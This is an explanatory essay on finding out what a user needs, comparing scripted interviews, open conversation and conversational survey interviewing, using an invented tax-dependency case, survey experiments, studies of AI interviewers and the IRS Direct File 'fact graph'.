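# Structured interviews and open conversation as ways to find out what a user needs

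## Structured and open interviewing: what each is and what each assumes

In a structured interview, the interviewer sets the topics, and usually the wording and order of the questions, before meeting the person. In an open conversation, the person chooses what to say, and the interviewer bases each question on what the person has said. A semi-structured interview falls between the two, with a fixed list of topics but free wording, order and follow-up. All three can help find out what someone asking for help needs when they have left out facts the answer depends on or have not decided what they want.

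Most of the thinking about these methods comes from people with purposes other than finding out what a user needs. Bedarf and Litkowski (1991), in *Using Structured Interviewing Techniques*, wrote for the auditors of the US Congress, who wanted uniform data that they could compare and add up. Their structured interviewer asks many people the same questions "in a precise manner" and offers each the same possible responses. Zhang and Wildemuth, in *Unstructured Interviews*, trace open interviewing to anthropology and sociology, where researchers hoped to hear about things they had not anticipated. A person asking for help does not want to be a data point or an informant, but both methods can still be used to find out what that person needs. A language model (an AI system, trained on text, that can hold a conversation) can now conduct either kind of interview.

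### One request, handled twice

In an invented case, Dana, who is single and lives in the United States, asks, "Can I claim my mother on my tax return?" Her mother rents a flat in another city. Her mother's income is $9,000 a year in untaxed Social Security and $6,000 a year from a taxable pension, and she spends all of it on rent and food. Dana pays her mother's uninsured medical bills, which came to $18,000 in 2026.

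Suppose Dana uses a script, such as *Whom may I claim as a dependent?*, an online tool from the IRS, the US federal tax agency. It takes about 15 minutes and covers marital status, relationship, income and support. Dana must provide more than half of her mother's support, and the IRS counts Social Security that the mother spends on herself as the mother's own contribution. Dana passes this test because she provides $18,000 of the $33,000 total. But her mother's gross income must also be below the IRS's 2026 limit of $5,300, and the pension alone exceeds it. The script therefore gives the correct answer, which is that Dana can't claim her mother as a dependent.

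Now suppose Dana talks to a helpful acquaintance instead. She describes the illness, the distance and the bills since spring. The acquaintance wonders whether living apart rules out the claim. It doesn't, because the IRS lists parents among the relatives who need not live with the taxpayer. The acquaintance then asks who pays for most things, and Dana says she does. Neither of them mentions the pension, which Dana thinks of as her mother's money and irrelevant to her own tax return, so the acquaintance wrongly tells her she can make the claim.

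The medical bills came up in the conversation, though, and Dana could save money by deducting them. The IRS lets a taxpayer deduct medical expenses paid for a parent who would have been a dependent if not for the income limit. The deduction covers only the part above 7.5% of the taxpayer's adjusted gross income, and only people who itemize can take it, which means listing their actual deductions instead of taking a standard amount. If Dana's income is $80,000 and she has $9,000 of other deductions, $12,000 of the bills counts. Her itemized deductions then total $21,000, which is $4,900 more than the standard deduction of $16,100 and saves her $1,078 at her 22% rate. If her parent had qualified as a dependent, she would have received a credit worth up to $500, according to Credit Karma's *Can you claim a parent as a dependent*. The IRS's list of information to have ready for the dependent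 interview does not include medical bills.

The example is contrived, since an acquaintance who knew about the income limit would have asked about the pension, and a longer script could have included medical bills. But it shows that coverage, the share of the relevant facts that an interview brings out, depends on what counts as relevant. The script covered everything relevant to the sentence Dana typed but missed most of what was relevant to her problem.

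A structured interview often begins with an unstructured step. The IRS's *Interactive Tax Assistant* is a menu of separate interviews, including one for dependents and another for filing status. A separate interview on the credit for other dependents requires the user to say whether they can claim the dependent. Dana has to choose an interview before she answers any questions, so she must already know what kind of question she has.

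### Five choices inside one word

Calling an interview "structured" runs together at least five decisions:

- who picks the topics;
- whether the author fixes the wording;
- whether the author fixes the order;
- whether people answer by choosing options or in free text;
- whether later questions depend on earlier answers.

These come apart in practice, as four familiar formats show.

| | Topics | Wording | Order | Answers | Later questions depend on earlier answers |
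|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper form | Author's | Fixed | Fixed | Mostly boxes and numbers | Hardly (at most "if no, go to question 9") |
| Branching program | Author's | Fixed | Fixed by rule | Mostly options and numbers | Yes, by rules written in advance |
| Semi-structured interview | Author's, with room for additions | Free | Free | Free speech | Yes, by the asker's judgment |
| Chat | Mostly the person's | Free | Free | Free text | Yes, by the asker's judgment |

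The last column causes confusion. Branching is a rule that makes the next prepared question depend on earlier answers, and it gives a fully scripted program some of the responsiveness people associate with conversation. The IRS's interview document for Direct File, a free online filing program, described filtering the questions so that taxpayers would see only those that could change an entry on the return. Similarly, the dependent interview needs the terms of an agreement among relatives only if no one person paid more than half of the support. If Dana and three siblings had paid 45%, 35%, 10% and 10%, that agreement would determine who could claim the dependent, because the IRS allows one of those who paid more than 10% to make the claim if the others in that group sign away their claim. Since Dana paid more than half, the interview can skip the topic. An interview can therefore adapt to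 the person and still be highly structured. The difference is whether an author decided how to adapt months earlier, by foreseeing the case, or the asker decides on the spot after hearing about it.

"Open" is a safer word than "unstructured" for interviews with little fixed structure. *Qualitative interviews in medical research* objects to "unstructured" altogether, because it says an interview with no structure could not be relied on to produce anything relevant. Zhang and Wildemuth's interviewers often carry a list of issues as a reminder, but they don't have to follow its order or wording.

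Two job interviews could both count as structured and have little in common. In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) checked 104 interviews described in the literature against a standard list of 15 components of structure, several of them about scoring answers. On average, the interviews had just under six of the components. About three quarters put the same questions to every applicant, but only 27% limited follow-up and prompting.

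This affects how much we can rely on the field's best-known result. Levashina and colleagues count twelve meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) that found structured job interviews more reliable and valid than unstructured ones. That is strong evidence about ranking applicants, where much of the purpose of structure is to treat everyone alike. Finding out what Dana needs doesn't involve ranking her against other daughters. Some of the advantage probably carries over, since a fixed list guards against forgetting things in any setting, but the meta-analyses don't measure how much.

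### Circumstances and goals

The pension and the medical bills are circumstances, which are facts about the user such as income, symptoms or who lives in the household. Questions about circumstances have a right answer. Goals are what the user wants, and the user may not have formed or stated them when the exchange begins. Dana might want a smaller tax bill, or she might want to know whether she can afford to keep her mother in the flat and have focused on tax because it was the part she could look up.

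*How to use and assess qualitative research methods* makes a related distinction when it recommends interviews for experiences, opinions and motivations "as opposed to facts or behaviours". That seems right as a rule of thumb, though a questionnaire can also ask about wishes. Answers about wishes are harder to check. A bank statement will show if Dana gives the wrong figure for the pension, but no document will show that she ticked "reduce my taxes" only because it was the nearest of four options. An interview method can therefore recover facts very well but fail on wishes, and a test that measures only facts will not reveal the failure.

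Researchers who evaluate AI interviewers often replace human participants with simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the person being interviewed. Any goal a simulated user has was written beforehand, so it is easy to check whether the interviewer found it. But this also makes the simulated user a poor imitation of someone who has not made up their mind.

Questions about a person's circumstances can be hard to answer when it is unclear whether the situation falls under a term in the question, such as whether a lamp counts as furniture. Such a case is called a complicated mapping, and the term "support" produces many of them. The IRS gives the example of a parent who receives $2,700, spends $2,400 on lodging and recreation, and saves the rest. Only the $2,400 counts as support. If asked what her mother contributes, Dana would reasonably give the whole income. Survey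 researchers have tested by experiment whether interviewers should be free to explain such terms.

### How a need becomes a question

The classic account of the gap between what people want and what they ask comes from library reference work. In 1968 Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on taped interviews with librarians and information specialists, many of them serving engineers and scientists, to describe four levels of need:

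1. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably cannot put into words.
2. The conscious need is a mental description of an ill-defined area of doubt, which comes out as a rambling statement.
3. The formalized need is a clear statement of the question in concrete terms.
4. The compromised need is the question recast to suit what the person thinks the system can deliver.

Dana's sentence belongs at the fourth level. Her need might have started as worry, then become a muddle about money and her mother, and then a formalized question (is there any tax relief for someone paying a parent's medical bills?). She asked about "claiming" because she has heard that people can claim things on tax returns.

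Taylor found that people tend to open with the compromised version of their question unless they know the librarian well. A request for a copy of *Aviation Week* led to work on a company proposal about commercial aviation. Another person wanted to verify that a certain place existed, and the request became a search about rat repellents. The librarian's skill was to work back from the compromised question to the formalized need, and sometimes to the conscious one, before planning a search.

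To do so, librarians collected five kinds of information: the subject, the person's motive, their background, how the inquiry fits the way the files are organized, and what sort of answer they would accept. Taylor thought the motive was probably the most critical. People often "cannot define what they want, but they can discuss why they need it". Dana would very likely have mentioned the bills if asked "what is this for?"

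Taylor contrasted the reference interview with talk between friends, in which the relevant remarks turn up at random over a long time. The librarian has to get more information in less time, and that takes direction and structure. Taylor's five standing topics, with free wording and free order, are effectively a semi-structured interview. He wanted systems to treat an inquiry as a description of an area of doubt, open to negotiation, and not as a command, a request for a specific item that the person has already assumed will satisfy the need. One of his librarians complained that getting the question in writing "doesn't help one bit", because writing gives no feedback.

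The evidence for Taylor's four levels is thin by later standards. He interviewed librarians rather than observing them at work, chose settings where users were motivated and knew their subject, and said that no quantitative data on the process existed. He presented the levels as convenient points on a continuum. Half a century later, Ruthven wrote in *The language of information need* that research inspired by Taylor had stayed largely conceptual, and set out to test the difference between conscious and formalized needs empirically. The scheme is best taken as a good description of something reference librarians recognized, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

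Language models have renewed interest in Taylor's four levels. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) argues that systems built on these models could support people at all four, since someone can type the rambling version of a need and still get a sensible response. That removes one reason to compress the need, but it does not undo compression that has already happened. An assistant that replies to Dana's sentence with a fluent summary of the dependency tests treats it as a command. To treat it as a question in Taylor's sense, the assistant would have to ask a clarifying question, which is one asked before answering to fill a gap in the request.

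### What each approach takes for granted

Whoever writes a script has to know in advance what matters. According to *Relations Between the Assumptions You can Make and the Form of Interview*, a teaching table from Simon Fraser University, a standardized approach suits an interviewer who knows the setting, has a clear idea of what they want to find out, is confident that it includes everything relevant, and can assume that everyone understands the words the same way. An interviewer who cannot assume these things should use a looser approach. Tax dependency meets the first three conditions about as well as any topic involving people could, because the law lists the tests. It does not meet the last, because people can understand words such as "support" differently. A script also covers only the people its writer planned for. The IRS designed the dependent interview for taxpayers who were citizens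 or resident aliens for the whole year, and sends others elsewhere.

An open conversation relies on the person volunteering the important fact or the interviewer being skilled enough to look for it. Zhang and Wildemuth write that the success of an open interview depends to a great extent on the interviewer's ability to come up with questions on the spot, and that the interviewer must keep choosing between following a new topic and staying with the main one. Relying on the person is even riskier. Dana did not mention the pension because she had no way of knowing that it mattered, and people cannot be expected to volunteer a fact whose relevance only an expert can see. This seems to be the best argument for prepared questions, and it is strongest when the unmentioned fact is a red flag, a symptom or fact that calls for urgent action whatever else is true.

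Interviewers can't ask about everything, because each has a question budget, the number of questions they can ask before time or patience runs out. Bedarf and Litkowski put the usual limit for a telephone interview at 20 to 30 minutes. Interviewers therefore have to choose which questions to ask, and the natural way to compare them is by value of information, which is how much better the decision is expected to be with the answer than without it.

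The odds in this example for Dana are made up. Suppose the acquaintance thinks there is a 70% chance that her mother's income is under the limit, a correct claim brings $500, and a mistaken one costs $200 in penalties and interest. Claiming without asking is worth 0.7 × $500 − 0.3 × $200, or $290 on average. Asking first, and claiming only if the income is low enough, is worth 0.7 × $500, or $350, so the income question is worth $60. Suppose also that one in five people who ask about claiming a parent has medical bills like Dana's and doesn't know they are deductible. If asking "what is this for?" reliably gets these people to mention their bills, that question is worth a fifth of $1,078, or about $216. If the share were one in twenty, it would be worth about $54, and the income question should come first.

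## Survey interviews: reading the question as written or explaining it

The US government recruits more than 60,000 households a month for the Current Population Survey and calculates the unemployment rate from their answers, according to *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents*. One question asks whether the person had more than one job last week. Suppose a woman who babysits for several families asks whether that is one job or several. Under the survey's official definition, babysitting for several employers is one job. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether the interviewer should tell her that.

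*Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) describes two views of how interviewers should ask questions. Fowler and Mangione argued in 1990 that interviewers should read each question exactly as written and let respondents interpret it. If a babysitter asks what counts as a job, the interviewer can repeat the question or tell her "whatever it means to you". Interviewers who explained the question might push her towards different answers, so the results would depend partly on who made the call. Suchman and Jordan replied in 1990 and 1991 that the same words don't mean the same thing to everyone. If one babysitter counts each family she works for as a job and another counts all her babysitting as one job, they have answered different questions. Suchman and Jordan wanted interviewers to keep the meaning constant, even if the wording had to change.

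Fowler and Mangione's followers judge a survey by whether it has low interviewer variance, which means that the answers don't depend on who asks. Their opponents judge it by whether the answers fit the survey's definitions. A survey can have low interviewer variance and still get answers that don't fit its definitions, because if no interviewer explains the question, babysitters can all misread it in the same way.

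Survey organizations have been inconsistent too. One manual for Current Population Survey interviewers told them to repeat a misunderstood question word for word, while a training guide for the same interviewers told them to "clear up misunderstandings before moving to the next question".

Researchers call the two techniques standardized and conversational interviewing. The second name is misleading here, because a conversational interviewer has much less freedom than someone holding an open conversation. The topics are fixed, and the interviewer reads each question as written. The interviewer may then explain it, ask about the respondent's circumstances and help find the right answer. Both techniques are therefore structured interviews, and the experiments that compare them test the effect of letting interviewers explain questions, not choose them.

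### A test with known right answers

Conrad, then a psychologist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Schober, a psychologist at the New School for Social Research, ran the best-known experiment, published in 1997. *How Interviewers’ Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes the design in full. Nobody can score answers about people's real lives without knowing the truth, so the respondents answered questions about fictional people and houses. They worked from floor plans, purchase receipts and short descriptions, which the interviewers, on the telephone, could not see.

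The 12 questions came from government surveys, four each on employment, housing and purchases. The agencies had already pretested them and published definitions of their main terms. For each respondent, half the scenarios were straightforward to match to the question and half were complicated. One question asked how many half bathrooms a house had. In the straightforward version, the floor plan showed a small room with a toilet and a sink. In the complicated version, the room had only one fixture, and the official definition requires two, so the room doesn't count. For household furniture, the straightforward case was an end table and the complicated one was a floor lamp, which the official definition excludes.

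Twenty-two professional interviewers from the Census Bureau conducted 43 interviews. All spent about an hour learning the definitions. They then practised for an hour, half using strict standardized interviewing, in which they could never give a definition, and half using conversational interviewing.

| | Accuracy, straightforward mappings | Accuracy, complicated mappings | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
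| Standardized | 97% | 28% | 3.41 minutes |
| Conversational | 98% | 87% | 11.47 minutes |

The abstract of the 1997 article, which appears in Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing*, gives the improvement for complicated mappings as "almost 60%". This is a gain of 59 percentage points, from 28% to 87%, so accuracy roughly tripled.

The 28% is strikingly low, since many of the questions needed only a yes or a no, and random guessing would have got about half of those right. Most respondents were probably using an ordinary meaning of the word that differed from the official one, rather than guessing. But the experimenters chose the awkward scenarios, so the figure measures how badly a standardized interview does on awkward cases, not how common those cases are.

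Whether explaining questions is worth the extra time depends on how common complicated mappings are. If a share *p* of mappings is complicated, the experiment's figures give an overall accuracy of 97 − 69*p* percent for standardized interviews and 98 − 11*p* percent for conversational ones, a gain of 1 + 58*p* points. In the experiment, *p* was one half, so conversational interviews gained 30 points, or between three and four more right answers out of 12, and took eight extra minutes. If only one mapping in twenty were complicated, the gain would be about 4 points, or half an answer per interview. Conrad and Schober advised using standardized interviewing only where the survey's designers can show that mappings are straightforward.

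Little evidence supported Fowler and Mangione's worry that interviewers might mislead people. Conversational interviewers gave explicit guidance on two thirds of the questions. Some of the guidance was wrong in 7% of those cases, and respondents gave a wrong answer in fewer than half of the cases with wrong guidance.

It is less clear how well the interviewers judged when to explain a question. Conrad and Schober report that the interviewers gave information on 90% of complicated mappings and about 3% of straightforward ones. The 3% is hard to reconcile with interviewers giving guidance on two thirds of all questions. It also conflicts with the pair's later account, in which interviewers spent a lot of time discussing mappings that didn't need it.

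### Explaining only when asked

Many survey organizations would accept a compromise in which interviewers read out a definition if the respondent asks for one. In a 1999 follow-up, *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker tested three such compromises with 33 new interviewers and 66 new respondents, using the same questions and scenarios as the earlier experiment. One group of interviewers read a scripted definition only when asked. Another group explained in their own words, also only when asked. A third group read the scripted definition whenever they thought the respondent needed it.

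On complicated mappings, all three techniques produced more accurate answers than strict standardization but less accurate ones than full conversational interviewing. Interviews using them took between 7.4 and 7.8 minutes. Across the five techniques from the two experiments, accuracy on complicated mappings rose almost linearly with interview length, by about 7% for each added minute. This too must mean percentage points, since a gain of 59 points over 8.06 minutes is 7.3 points a minute. However, this trend is based on five group figures, and extra minutes don't improve answers by themselves. In 26 cases interviewers read out accurate but irrelevant parts of a definition, and respondents got only 10 of those answers right.

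Explaining a question on request helps only people who know they need help. Someone who thinks a lamp is obviously furniture has no reason to ask. The experimenters were also strict about what counted as asking. "Does babysitting for two families count as one job or two?" counted, but "Well, I babysit for two families" did not, although an attentive listener would hear a question in it. Among the four groups in which interviewers could explain, answers were more accurate when interviewers could do so without being asked. Schober and colleagues concluded that the timing of an explanation may matter more than its wording.

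Dana's case is similar. If a tax program asks whether she provides more than half of her mother's "support" and puts the definition behind a help button, the people who read the definition will be those who already suspect that the word has a special meaning.

### The same questions in real households

The laboratory results would matter little if complicated mappings were rare in real life, so Conrad and Schober tested ten of these government questions on a national sample of 227 people. Interviewers telephoned each person twice, about a week apart. The first interview was always standardized, and the second was standardized for 118 people and conversational for 109.

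The researchers had no records to check the answers against, so they used two indirect measures. The first was how often people changed their answers between two interviews. When both interviews were standardized, people changed 11.0% of their answers, presumably through slips and faulty memory. When the second was conversational, they changed 21.8%. Because more change could just mean more confusion, the researchers also asked people who said they had bought something to list what they bought, then compared the lists with the official definitions. In standardized interviews, 57% of the purchases belonged in the category, compared with 95% in conversational ones.

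One respondent told the first interviewer that five people lived in the home, then mentioned a sister at college. The interviewer asked how many people the respondent would say lived there, and the respondent still said five. A week later, a conversational interviewer explained that people away at school don't count, and the respondent changed the answer to four.

That interviewer volunteered the rule, as conversational interviewers nearly always had to. In the transcripts the researchers studied closely, respondents explicitly asked for clarification on only 6 of 165 questions, even though the interviewers had encouraged them to ask. Interviewers explained 143 of the questions, often before the respondent had said anything. Three quarters of these explanations did not change the answer. The median conversational interview took nine minutes, compared with five for a standardized one, so the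 added time was much smaller than in the laboratory.

The agencies could prevent some misreadings by rewriting their questions, but not all, as Conrad and Schober found when they sorted the misreadings by type. For a question about moving expenses, 130 of 139 misreadings were of two kinds: people counted the cost of transporting themselves, or they counted a move they had done on their own with a rented truck. Asking about "professional moving, not including your own transportation costs" would probably have prevented most of them. But misreadings of "household furniture" involved 23 of the 26 parts of its definition. No rewording of a reasonable length could deal with all of those, and asking about each part separately would take every respondent at least as long as a conversation. People who write scripts can use the same test. Better wording is the easier remedy when a few kinds of misreading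 account for most of them, but otherwise somebody has to be able to explain the question.

Conrad and Schober limited their claims to factual questions on topics that aren't sensitive. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, extended the method to opinions. They asked 490 people ten questions twice in one telephone call, with the second round either standardized or conversational. People changed 6.8% of their answers to factual questions when the second round was standardized and 9.0% when it was conversational. For opinion questions, the figures were 19.7% and 27.8%. The conversational round took 3.42 minutes, compared with 2.41 for the standardized one.

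Hubbard and colleagues take the extra changes as a sign of better understanding for both kinds of question. That is less convincing for opinions, because there is no list of purchases to check them against. Most of the effect on opinions also came from definitions of the answer scale. For a question about driving while tired, interviewers explained that "extremely risky" meant an accident every time. Someone who then picks a lower number has understood the scale better, but her view of tired driving may not have changed. The pattern held when the researchers left that question out, though only four opinion questions remained.

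### Does explaining make the answers depend on the interviewer?

None of these experiments could fully resolve the original worry about bias. Interviewer effects are differences in answers caused by who asked the question. They account for 1% to 12% of the variance in answers to face-to-face surveys, and usually less than 2%, according to *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*.

Even small interviewer effects can make a survey much less precise when each interviewer questions many people. If ρ is the share of variance due to interviewers and *m* is the number of interviews each one conducts, the variance of a survey average grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(*m* − 1). With ρ at 2% and 30 interviews each, the factor is 1.58, so a survey of 1,800 people is about as precise as one of 1,140 people without interviewer effects. According to *Collaborative Research*, a project summary from the Institute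 for Social Research, government agencies have been reluctant to adopt conversational interviewing because they fear a larger ρ and because it takes more time.

West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) tested this fear in Germany in *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?* West (2019) describes the set-up in *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components in Two Groups*. Sixty interviewers worked in 15 areas. Each area had four interviewers, two trained in each technique. The researchers randomly assigned 120 people to each interviewer, so that differences between interviewers' results could not simply reflect differences between neighbourhoods. The sample came from official employment records, which the researchers could use to check some of the answers.

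Interviewer variance was significantly higher with conversational interviewing on only 5 of 55 items. With that many tests, chance would produce two or three significant differences at the usual 5% threshold. Where variance rose, lower bias more than offset it, as measured by mean squared error (the squared bias plus the variance). Suppose, with invented numbers, that misunderstandings push an estimate 5 points too high and explaining the question cuts that to 2. The squared bias falls from 25 to 4, so even if the variance doubles from 3 to 6, the total error drops from 28 to 10.

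The worry has some basis, though. West found that conversational interviewers differed substantially in the errors they recorded on one question, about the longest period of continuous employment in the past 20 years, and he wondered whether some of them applied the technique unevenly. Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018), in *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, coded 111 of the German interviews in detail and found that interviewers gave explanations to people who had shown no sign of confusion, as interviewers had in the American study.

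Interviewer variance matters little in Dana's case because nobody is comparing Dana with other people. It matters again when an office uses the answers to decide which applicants get something, because applicants in the same circumstances should get the same result.

### What people admit, and to whom

Explaining a question requires an interviewer, which can make people less candid. In *Video in Survey Interviews*, respondents who spoke to a live interviewer over video disclosed less sensitive information, skipped more sensitive questions and rounded their numbers more than respondents who completed the survey by themselves. The live interviewer also helped in some ways, since respondents were less likely to give the same answer to every statement in a list. They were also more satisfied with the experience despite disclosing less, so satisfaction is a poor guide to candor.

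The interviewer's age can also affect answers. *The effect of interviewer-respondent age difference on the reporting of sexual activity* draws on surveys in 21 countries. In most of them, both women and men were less likely to report ever having had sex if the interviewer was at least ten years older. Researchers generally assume that higher reporting is more accurate, which is reasonable for stigmatized behaviour but hard to verify without records.

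The effect of a conversational style is less clear when the interviewer is a machine. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on automated interviewers; three of its four authors work at a company in the field. It cites a long line of studies suggesting that people may be more forthcoming in automated, self-administered surveys than with a human interviewer. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Rhim and colleagues, in which more conversational chatbots drew more self-disclosure but also slightly more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. People can say more about themselves and still play down the embarrassing parts, so the amount someone tells a friendly chatbot is weak evidence that they have disclosed an important but embarrassing fact.

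None of the studies reviewed here compares an explained question with a plain form on a sensitive topic, and Conrad and Schober expressly left out subjects such as drug use and sexual partners. The best guess from the separate findings is that an intake interview covering household income and drinking should offer explanations for the income questions and let people answer the drinking questions in private.

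### Language models as survey interviewers

A language model can explain a term at any length and as often as needed, without anyone having to pay an interviewer. Tirumala and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which an AI voice interviewer administered a 123-question survey in about 30 minutes. Such systems can repeat a question, clarify it on request, and ask again when someone answers "Liberal" but the options are "Somewhat Liberal" and "Very Liberal".

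But clarifying on request did only moderately well in 1999, because people seldom ask. To do better, an interviewer has to spot misunderstandings that respondents don't mention. Human interviewers get some help from how people speak and where they look. Conrad summarizes a 2012 experiment in which answers containing "um"s and other stumbles were less reliable than fluent ones, and respondents who looked away while answering were more likely to give a problematic answer. Typed chat has none of these cues, and the voice systems that Tirumala and colleagues reviewed converted speech to text before the model received it, which removed the tone of voice. A model could instead put the awkward part of the definition straight after the question, as the human interviewers often did, but everyone would then have to read or listen to it.

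The larger experiments with language models have instead tested asking people to say more about their answers. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly divided about 1,800 people into three groups for a web survey on politics, news and work. One group had no follow-up questions. In another, a chatbot sorted each open answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. In the third, the chatbot asked for more detail or a more relevant answer, with at most one follow-up per question.

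Requests for detail made answers to the opinion questions more specific, and people gave more reasons. The average interview took six minutes instead of three. Two to three percent more people dropped out at the first question, though later questions had no such effect, and those who finished found the survey slightly less easy and satisfying. The chatbot followed up on at least 96% of the answers to every question, so even a respondent who had already given a full answer was very likely to get another question.

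In the confirmation group, the chatbot proposed a category and asked whether it was right. Respondents said yes about 95% of the time, averaged over the five items, but human coders who read a sample of the same kinds of answers agreed with the chatbot's category only about 75% of the time. Coders also judged that between 10% and 40% of answers fitted none of the categories, whereas fewer than 5% of respondents chose that option. Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. The chatbot ran on a descendant of GPT-3, a model from 2020. A current model would sort answers better, but that is no reason to expect people to agree less readily. An assistant that summarizes a request and asks "is that right?" should therefore not take a yes as proof that the summary is correct.

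In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) gave the model much more freedom. Their AI interviewer held semi-structured interviews on migration policy in Germany, and respondents then filled in a standard survey on the same subject. The researchers assigned 1,039 people to speak, type or choose between the two.

Respondents who finished rated the AI interview at least as highly as the standard survey on most points, and a large majority thought it captured their views better. Yet many of them would prefer the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed. Typing takes effort, and people in the chat wrote about 300 words on average, half as many as people who spoke. Their answers also grew shorter after roughly the tenth exchange. Those who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the AI interview. These ratings probably make the method look better than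 it is, because the analysis covers only 571 people. Some of the others were excluded because the researchers could not match their interview to their survey, but many gave up, particularly those who had to use voice.

The interviews did bring out things that the standard questions missed. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, had fairly similar average scores on a scale from easing to restricting immigration. But in conversation, 19% of what SPD supporters said about the issue concerned social cohesion, against 9% for FDP supporters. This is an advantage for learning how people think, which is closer to finding out their goals than their circumstances. But opinions on migration have no right answers, so we can't tell from the study whether an AI interviewer would get the number of half bathrooms right. Wuttke and colleagues also warn about switching models. They had tuned their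 instructions for GPT-4o, and when they tried the newer GPT-5 before the main study, it asked too many follow-up questions and the interviews ran far too long, so they went back to the older model.

Qin, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ConvScale*, tried to derive questionnaire scores from a conversation. They used a ten-item scale of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can handle difficulties, with statements such as "I can usually handle whatever comes my way". An AI interviewer talked through the ten topics, following up until it had enough material on each, instead of asking people to rate the statements. Another AI component then picked out the relevant remarks and assigned the ratings. Eighteen people did both the interview and the ordinary questionnaire, in varying order.

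Average scores from the two methods did not differ significantly, but with 18 people only a large difference would have been significant. The correlation between a person's two overall scores was 0.58, so the two methods ranked people in a similar but far from identical order. The interview's items were also less consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the items of a scale rise and fall together, was 0.598 for the interview and 0.849 for the questionnaire. One likely reason is that people rate themselves in general on a questionnaire but give particular examples in conversation. Several participants complained that the AI had judged a lasting trait from a single story.

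When a participant's rating of an item differed from the AI's, Qin and colleagues showed the participant both ratings and the AI's reasons, then asked for a final score. Participants chose the AI's rating in 38 of 72 cases and their own in 31. Some explained that they had underrated themselves and that the interview had reminded them of what they could do. Others may have deferred to the AI because it gave reasons, as Barari's respondents agreed with their chatbot. The experiment could not distinguish between these two reasons for choosing the AI's rating.

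## Tax software: turning rules into a series of questions

A survey interviewer can explain a question to someone who has misread it. Tax software usually has nobody to do that, so its developers have to anticipate misreadings. They have to turn conditions and exceptions written in legal language into questions that someone like Dana can answer from memory or from papers at home.

### From a rule to a question tree

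The writer of a tax interview turns each condition in a rule into a question, then orders them so that early answers make later questions unnecessary. The program stores the answers as facts and uses them to fill in the form. The table shows the result for the rule that stopped Dana from claiming her mother, leaving out a few conditions, such as citizenship, that rarely decide the matter.

| Condition | Question | What Dana's answer does |
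|---|---|---|
| The person is a listed relative or lived with the taxpayer all year | "Who would you like to claim?" | "My mother" meets the condition, so the program skips the questions about living together |
| Nobody else can claim the taxpayer | "Can anyone claim you as a dependent?" | "No" lets the interview continue |
| The relative's gross income is below $5,300 | "How much did your mother get from pensions, wages, interest and rent?" | "$6,000" fails the condition, so the interview can stop |
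| The taxpayer provides more than half of the relative's support | "What did your mother's living costs come to, and who paid them?" | The program never asks |

The income question avoids the term "gross income" because Dana might include her mother's $9,000 of untaxed Social Security. The plainer wording requires a follow-up question for people with higher incomes, who do pay tax on part of their Social Security.

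Income comes before support because it is quicker to ask about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the income condition takes two questions and rules out 40% of people, while support takes eight questions and rules out 30%. If the two are independent, asking about income first takes 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 questions on average, and asking about support first takes 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 9.4. In general, the author should start with the condition most likely to end the interview per question asked.

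But stopping early is safe only if no other rule needs the skipped answers. Dana's deduction for her mother's medical bills also depends on the support condition, so a program that prepares her whole return still needs that answer. Such a program has to let many rules use the same facts.

### How Direct File decided what to ask

Direct File, the IRS's free filing program, ran for the 2024 and 2025 filing seasons. It is unusually well documented because the IRS published most of its code. In *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology* (2026), Thomas, Given and Zucker, who worked on the program, describe its central component, the "fact graph". The team described the tax rules as a network of facts rather than drawing every possible path through the interview. The software used this network to work out which questions still mattered.

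The graph has two kinds of fact, as an engineer explains in Unplanned Obsolescence's *XML is a Cheap DSL* (2026). Writable facts hold the user's answers, such as whether they are 65 or older. The program calculates derived facts from other facts. For example, the amount a taxpayer owes is total tax minus total payments, and each of those totals is calculated from other facts in a chain that traces back to the user's answers.

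The program can often settle a derived fact before it has all the answers. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a child who might qualify a taxpayer for the earned income tax credit, a benefit for people with low to moderate earnings. The child must live with the taxpayer and pass an age test, which requires being under 19, under 24 and a full-time student, or entirely disabled at any age. A 17-year-old passes the age test whether or not she is a student, so the program skips that question but still asks where she lives. If the taxpayer then corrects the child's date of birth, making her 22, the test could depend on whether she is a student, so the program goes back and asks.

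Chris Given, who first wrote the fact graph, says it can prove that "none of the unasked questions would have changed the bottom line". An open conversation can't offer that guarantee. But the proof covers only the rules in the graph. Direct File handled the standard deduction but not itemized deductions, according to *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. Direct File could therefore have proved that it had asked Dana everything relevant under those rules without ever asking about the medical bills.

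The IRS therefore had to turn away people whose returns needed something the program lacked. An online eligibility checker screened people before they logged in. Inside the program, engineers used "knockouts," a term from their notes, *Tax Logic*. A knockout is a fact that marks the user's case as unsupported, and it is linked to a screen that ends the interview. Direct File then referred the user to other ways of filing.

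Screening works badly when people don't know the answer to the screening question. For 2025, the Direct File team added a credit for elderly and disabled people, although fewer than 75,000 taxpayers claim it each year. The IRS (2025) explained that taxpayers could hardly tell whether they qualified without doing the calculation, so a warning that the program lacked the credit would not have helped them. Economic Security Project's *Direct File and tax scope* reports that questions about eligibility were still the largest source of support requests.

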